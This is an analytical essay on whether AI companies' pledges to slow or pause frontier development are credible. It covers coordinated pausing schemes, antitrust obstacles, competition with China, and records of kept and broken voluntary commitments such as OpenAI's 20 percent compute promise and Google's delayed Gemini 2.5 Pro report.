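Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any of them failed its tests. Or governments could require both the testing and the pausing.

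This condition is much easier to meet than one that requires a worldwide verification system, because a single failed test is enough. It also gives companies more reason to test. A company that would have to stop alone after a failure has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities. If a failure also stopped its rivals, the company would lose less by looking. But a company that is behind might still be tempted to keep racing while the leader paused, so the voluntary version faces a prisoner's dilemma.

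The scheme covers all frontier developers, so it is reasonably clear who else would have to pause, even without a list of names. Alaga and Schuett left open how badly a model must fail, which other models count as similar, and how safe they must be before work resumes. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but people can agree with that and still disagree about every actual model. The scheme also has no automatic check that companies have paused. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes, or an auditor who could read documents and interview employees.

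The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to the kind of event that coordinated pausing is meant to address. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei wrote in September that every frontier developer should "act as if OAI-HF [the Hugging Face attack] had happened to them". Coordinated pausing would make that principle a rule, but only if somebody could decide which other companies' models were similar enough to require a pause.

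### The conditions in Amodei's plan

Under the second step of Amodei's plan, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and evaluators inside each company could see whether it was keeping its commitments. In his summary of the step, Amodei refers to "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" but gives no rate or duration and does not name the other companies. The step also depends on those companies agreeing and on governments supporting the kinds of coordination that are legally difficult.

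There is some evidence that developers have tried to make a coordinated slowdown possible. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that the talks Anthropic promised in June were meant to settle whether such a slowdown was practical. According to OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, the company had by mid-September been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that did not want its condition met would have had little reason to suggest a law that could meet it, although publishing an outline takes little effort.

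Government support has been narrower than the plan requires. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic could fairly cite the accord as progress towards shared safety practices, but it brought the companies no closer to a limit on speed.

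In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. This is more a request to governments than a pledge by Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists several possible agreements that Amodei set out, in order of difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, might be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that can improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

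The easiest of these agreements would restrain Anthropic least. The company would give up almost nothing under a ban on building biological weapons with AI, so even if the ban were 60 percent likely, supporting it would be weak evidence of Anthropic's willingness to slow down. Under a speed limit it might give up 10 units, but at a likelihood of 2 percent the expected loss is again only 0.2. Readers should therefore judge the third step by what Anthropic does to make the speed limit more likely. In November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does much less to restrain developers than a limit on training would.

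In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. The proposal centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other. It identifies the main counterparts and the activities to restrict more specifically than Amodei's summary does. It does worse on reachability because it would halt dangerous advances in capability, which neither government has shown any wish to do.

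Amodei's November essay also contains a promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The condition is a belief held by Anthropic's leaders, so outsiders could not tell when it had been met.

### Antitrust law as obstacle and excuse

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly is risky under either approach, because customers may get a worse product for the same money.

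Amodei raised this problem himself. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant sharing safety methods and Amodei meant limiting speed, because comparing ways to test a model carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next one.

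On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable, and they seek triple damages and an order to stop.

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* built their case from public statements and press reports, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. They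 have no internal documents, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

News outlets had reported no motion or ruling in the case by early December. The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives agreed to something, which may be difficult because Demis Hassabis wrote that the details still needed to be worked out. If the statements were empty, as critics claim, the subscribers lost nothing as a result of them.

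The lawsuit makes conditional pledges harder to judge, because a company that said exactly which rivals must slow down, by how much and for how long would pass several of the tests but also give plaintiffs a clearer offer to quote. Vague wording about rivals may therefore reflect legal caution. The companies don't have that reason to be vague about what they will do alone or what law they want Congress to pass.

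For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many of those wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that safety did not govern their incentives.

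A more serious legal difficulty, according to one respondent, is that competitors may not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The Supreme Court applied this rule in a 1978 case, when it rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. The respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops.

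Others think antitrust law already leaves developers room to cooperate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer developers different degrees of protection. Alaga and Schuett suggest that notifying companies through a third party might avoid some of the legal problems. Hanley and Rao (2026) go furthest in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

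Companies could help settle whether antitrust law prevents them from agreeing to joint limits. They can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which officials state whether they would challenge it. A developer that sincerely wanted joint limits could submit a draft. If officials refused to clear it or didn't answer, the developer would have good evidence that the law was in its way. A developer that kept mentioning antitrust law but never submitted anything would look more like it was using the law as an excuse. Some hesitation would still be reasonable, because even a favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits.

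### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks gave the companies a harder test on 12 September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. His argument is good, since antitrust law does not stop a company from deciding on its own to delay training its next model. But either company would risk losing ground to the other, and to developers Sacks didn't mention, by slowing down on its own. If they agreed to slow down together, they would be doing what the subscribers have sued them for.

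Anthropic had already committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. These commitments address the complaint that the companies would do nothing alone, but not the challenge to slow down, because a company can admit evaluators and still race its rivals.

The race game makes slowing down alone look more hopeless than it is, because each company chooses only once. Suppose instead that the companies choose, and are scored, every month. A company that slows down for one month while its rival races scores 0 instead of 2. If the rival then follows, both score 3 instead of 2 in every later month. With a 20 percent chance that the rival follows, slowing down first raises the company's expected total score if the joint slowdown would last more than ten months. A short trial can therefore make sense even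 when an indefinite unilateral stop doesn't. This calculation fails if the company could never regain its position after one lost month, which may happen if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

A company's refusal to stop indefinitely while others continue is weak evidence about its sincerity. There is somewhat more reason to doubt a company that will never go first, even briefly and when it could do so without serious harm to its position.

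### Would China's developers wait?

Many people who accept that American companies could slow down together think China would take advantage. After the staff letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The US Treasury made a similar argument in September, when Axios quoted it as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

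The argument about China is stronger against a slowdown by the whole American industry than against one by a single company. If Anthropic alone stops for two months, OpenAI or Google will soon have the best American model, and the country's lead over China will hardly change. A developer that refuses to slow down alone should therefore cite its American rivals as the reason. China is the better reason for refusing a slowdown that all of them would join.

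Even then, the lead allows some delay. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese catch up after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress at their normal speed, so they have gained nine months for safety work. They would have gained the same nine months by stopping completely, because the Chinese would have caught up after nine months. The Americans can never gain more time than the length of their lead, however they spread the slowdown.

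Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but also that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, which he estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months. Coordination among American companies could therefore provide a year at most, and probably less. The rest would have to come from a Chinese slowdown or a longer lead. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips, which may lengthen the lead but could also make China less willing to agree. Chinese progress might slow somewhat without an agreement if it depends partly on learning from American research.

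Nobody yet knows how China would respond to a serious offer to slow down. In the race game, a government that is certain its rival will race should race too, even if it would prefer a joint slowdown, and officials in Beijing may reason the same way about Washington. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. An executive who sincerely cites China as the reason for not slowing down should support that work, because opposing the talks makes it harder to meet the executive's own condition that China slow down too.

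## What became of earlier voluntary commitments

Before the leading AI companies talked of slowing down together, they made promises to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some also made promises of their own. Outsiders can now compare these promises with what the companies did. Those with a date or a number are the easiest to judge, but the companies made few of them.

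### Eight promises at the White House

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the voluntary commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find faults (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who reported weaknesses, and label AI-generated audio and images. Finally, they agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with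 problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of these commitments restrained the pace of development, and the last was to develop and deploy more frontier systems. The companies said they were committing themselves immediately, but the text set no deadlines and assigned no one to check compliance. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than existing frontier models such as GPT-4. A developer that trailed the leader could therefore release a new model without having to publish a report on it.

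### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what the item described. Two of them scored every company independently. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team settled by discussion.

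Companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta scored 67 percent each, and Apple came last with 13. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic means little because it is a single item, and the two scorers had disagreed on about seven items per company. The gap between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's 4 is too large for such disagreement to explain, although Apple had signed a year later.

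The table gives the scores for each promise, on average and for four of the frontier developers.

| Promise | Average of 16 companies | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Research harms to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
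| Red-team new models | 35% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Reward reports of weaknesses | 34% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The score for labelling is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks, though the eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is the 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' summary or the 23 percent in their detailed results. The two figures differ because Palantir gets no points in the summary but full marks in the detailed results.

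All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

A kept promise is weak evidence of sincerity if keeping it also helps sell the product. Suppose a sincere company keeps a promise that goes against its commercial interests nine times out of ten, and a company that is only positioning itself keeps it three times out of ten. An observer who thought the two kinds of company equally likely should raise the chance of sincerity to 75 percent after seeing the promise kept, and lower it to 12.5 percent after seeing it broken. But if both would almost always keep the promise because customers like it, seeing it kept should leave the chance close to 50 percent. A promise to describe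 a model's capabilities is of that kind, whereas a promise to let a government test the model is riskier for the company.

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published, so their scores can be too low or too high. A company may protect its model weights well but publish nothing about it, since details could help a thief and the only commitment that required publication was the promise to report on models. Other companies may have earned points that their overall conduct didn't deserve. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

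We also can't tell from the scores how much the promises changed what the companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. A company that was already publishing safety reports before July 2023 earned the same points as one that started because of its promise. The researchers scored no companies that had refused to sign, so the study has no comparison group.

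### The Seoul commitments and their one deadline

The governments of Britain and South Korea announced a second set of promises from AI companies on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen companies, including all the large American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and Musk's xAI. Four more joined later.

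These companies went much further than the White House signatories had. Each promised to decide which severe risks it considered intolerable, set thresholds for them, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

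But each company would set its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and would judge for itself whether a model had reached one and whether its safeguards were good enough. It could also change its approach if it publicly explained why. An outsider who suspected a breach would have had to dispute the company's judgement at every step, usually without seeing the test results.

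Every company made an easily checked promise to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds and procedures, by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. Twelve companies had done so by March, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the twenty signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies.

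The count depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document was about AI that runs on its devices. The largest American developers had all published something, so the figure of twelve out of twenty understates how well they met the deadline.

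Meeting the deadline didn't require much, however. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks the Seoul promises, checked the content of the frameworks as well as the date, and found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen had fallen short on at least part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI alongside Mistral. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. Much of the wording was also too vague to determine whether a company had kept its commitments, which is a more serious problem for anyone judging promises.

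### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, also grades AI companies twice a year. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals.

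Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping very powerful systems under control, and none got more than a D+ in it. The institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full safety framework, sixteen months after the deadline both had accepted in Seoul.

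The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had replaced it.

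The index covers more of a company's conduct than Wang and colleagues did, including incidents and military work, but it relies more on judgement. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. The institute's own views also affect what the index measures, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A developer that sincerely disagreed with the statement could lose credit for not endorsing it. This makes the index less useful for comparing companies whose grades are close, but readers can still check whether a company changed a promise by comparing the old wording with the new.

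### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It made an unusually specific promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute here means the use of the specialised chips on which developers train and run their models.

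The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, moving its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI allocated its chips every quarter, and researchers could request more between allocations. By these accounts, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman then returned. One said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

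The sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but former employees have said similar things under their own names. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many of its researchers left "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). The New Yorker later estimated that the team got about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

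Even so, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

The words "secured to date" also made the promise smaller than many readers thought. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and doubled its total every year, reaching 1,600 units by July 2027. A fifth of the original stock would be 20 units, or 1.25 percent of the new total. Readers who thought the promise covered a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would expect 320.

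Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI would honour the promise and what steps it was taking to do so. If it would not, they asked what percentage it was actually allocating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports the reply from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. He wrote that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years and had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman also described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post that NDTV reproduced.

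Kwon had a point, because OpenAI did say in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it also said the compute was for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety. If work on making ChatGPT refuse harmful requests counts too, OpenAI could meet the target with research it needed for its products anyway. Kwon's reply also doesn't explain why managers would refuse chips to the team OpenAI had created for this problem.

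OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it in July 2023, then found, as demand for ChatGPT grew, that every chip had a more profitable use. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. A promise to supply chips over several years is what Quek calls an installment cost, and OpenAI could stop supplying them without outsiders noticing. The problem became public only through resignations and leaks. Wang and colleagues' scores don't reflect any of this because they exclude leaks and press reports. OpenAI earned their point for advancing safety research in the same year that it disbanded the team, but not their point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

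### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports at the White House, in a G7 code of conduct and in Seoul. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later.

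Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to frontier AI development, then published an open letter signed by 60 British lawmakers. The signatories wanted Google to commit to a timetable for safety reports and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who had tested each model, Nolan (2025) reported on 29 August in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

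Google DeepMind replied in a statement to TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had checked the model. But *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that the company confirmed the institute had received the model only after its public release.

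Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. At the White House it promised to publish a report for every significant new model in scope, with no deadline, and it did eventually publish the report. In Seoul it promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it did test before release, and that wording let it decide whether the British institute should see the model first. Even PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the Seoul commitment.

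PauseAI has a better case on the Seoul promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks. Google did not answer journalists who asked in April whether government evaluators had tested the model, and gave a clear answer only in August, after the lawmakers had complained. The Seoul text sets no deadline for this either, but an explanation five months after release came too late for anyone who wanted to know about the testing before using the model.

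Google had first released the model as a "preview" and said in May that a detailed technical report would follow with the final version. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. That would close a loophole in the wording that other developers could also use. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models were more capable. The Seoul promises cover only frontier models, so a company that classifies its own models can choose which ones it has to report on.

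Four large developers agreed to give governments early access for testing before release at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Five months later, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute such access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Publishing a report three weeks late is much less serious than continuing development after promising to stop, and Google may well have tested the model properly. The delay is still informative because a company that already has its test results can write a model card in days, and Google chose to release the model first. If it would not hold back a model for a few days to finish a document, we should be careful about assuming that it would hold one back for months because it made a similarly worded promise.

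### Chemical plants

Other industries have been making voluntary promises for longer, and researchers have had better data to judge them by. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its early years the programme had no explicit penalties for members that didn't comply.

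Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) measured the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American law required factories to report their toxic chemical releases each year whether or not their owners had joined, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies. They found no sign that membership had sped up improvement, and members were improving more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

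AI companies have a similar incentive because an accident at one can hurt them all, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Each benefits if the industry looks responsible, but may leave the burden of acting responsibly to its rivals. Like the early Responsible Care program, the White House and Seoul commitments have no penalties. The chemical industry's trade association later required members to get certificates from outside auditors, which would be a natural change for AI commitments too.

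The finding that the worst polluters were most eager to join may not carry over to AI. Among the White House signatories, the companies that joined first scored best, although Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, not harm. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, because practically every Western frontier developer signed. A chemical plant releases a measurable amount of pollution every year, but the disasters that AI companies promise to prevent may happen once or never, so several years without one would be weak evidence that a developer had kept its word.

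### Climate reports

Many companies have also promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke have measured how much of this is cheap talk. They used ClimateBert, a language model they had trained on texts about climate, to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports and sort them into specific and vague. Their index of cheap talk is the share that are vague.

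*Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022) examined companies that had endorsed voluntary guidelines for reporting climate risks to investors. Endorsement brought little useful disclosure, and companies mostly reported the information that mattered least. A 2024 follow-up study found more cheap talk, or vague wording, among companies that supported the guidelines, and less among those that organised investors had singled out for pressure. Companies with more cheap talk also tended to have faster-growing emissions. These are correlations, so vague wording may not cause emissions to grow faster, but they suggest that it can be a warning sign.

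Researchers could apply the same method to AI companies' safety frameworks and executives' essays, where it would quickly flag phrases such as "slow or temporarily pause" that give no rate or date. But vagueness is only part of what makes a statement cheap talk in Farrell and Rabin's sense. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge specified an amount, a purpose and a period, so a classifier like ClimateBert would probably have counted it as specific. The pledge was still close to cheap talk, because nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company used its chips.

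The climate researchers could also check a company's words against its emissions, as King and Lenox could check membership against toxic releases. AI has no comparable public figure for safety or speed. A developer could supply one by reporting every quarter how much compute it used for safety research and how much for training more capable models, using definitions an auditor had approved in advance. If OpenAI had done this from July 2023, the senators would not have needed to ask whether it was keeping its promise.

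## Company rules that promise to stop

Since 2023 the leading developers have also written their own rules about when they would stop. Anthropic published its rule in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Such a rule ought to be better evidence than an executive's essay, because the company names the danger in advance and readers can later compare the wording with what happened. But the company interprets its own rule and can rewrite it. By the spring of 2026 all three had given themselves room to continue if their rivals did.

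### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these rules are if-then commitments, which set out what a company will do if a model shows a particular danger sign. A complete commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, the safeguards that a model over the threshold must have, and what the company will do if those safeguards are missing.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models' abilities in this field and protects those that may be over the threshold with filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. Only the fourth part, the consequence of missing safeguards, can force a company to stop, and Anthropic has changed that part the most.

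Anthropic found testing harder than it expected. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

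A rule therefore has to specify what happens when the danger is uncertain. Suppose a company's experts see a 40 percent chance that a new model is over the threshold. The company can carry on if the rule applies only once they have demonstrated the danger, but it must act if the rule applies until they have ruled the danger out. Anthropic chose the cautious reading in May 2025, when it switched on its stricter safeguards without being sure it needed them. OpenAI did the same in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

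The strength of a rule also depends on who judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, who can amend the text, and what the company would lose by breaking it. A rule does little to constrain a company if the company's executives make that judgment, its board can amend the text, and nobody can impose a penalty.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter of April 2018, long before anyone wrote an if-then framework, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be that the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said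 it made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

OpenAI would have given up its business by keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing, so the clause looks like a costly signal. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was close enough, shared its values and took enough care, and it could deny any of the three for as long as it wanted to compete. When the leading developers are only months apart, it could also say that no rival was clearly going to get there first. The Charter contains no test for when the clause applies and no penalty for ignoring it, and OpenAI has never invoked it. OpenAI risked little by making the promise, as with any conditional pledge that is very unlikely to take effect.

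### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, dated 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. Models at higher levels needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to develop them once it knew more.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it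 would consult governments before using it.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the promise but loosened the terms. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. In a footnote, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, because its contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, left out this exception and still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

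Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy, and its page of policy updates lists several cases where it did not follow the rules to the letter (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These were small failures, and the company reported them itself. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

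Anthropic made two changes in 2025, closer to the time when its rule would apply. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May, it narrowed the security standard for level 3 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had an argument for this change, since it was more worried about large numbers of users getting round the filters than about a few employees stealing a model. But the change also made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic first applied level 3 to a model and had to meet it.

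### What the 2026 revision withdrew

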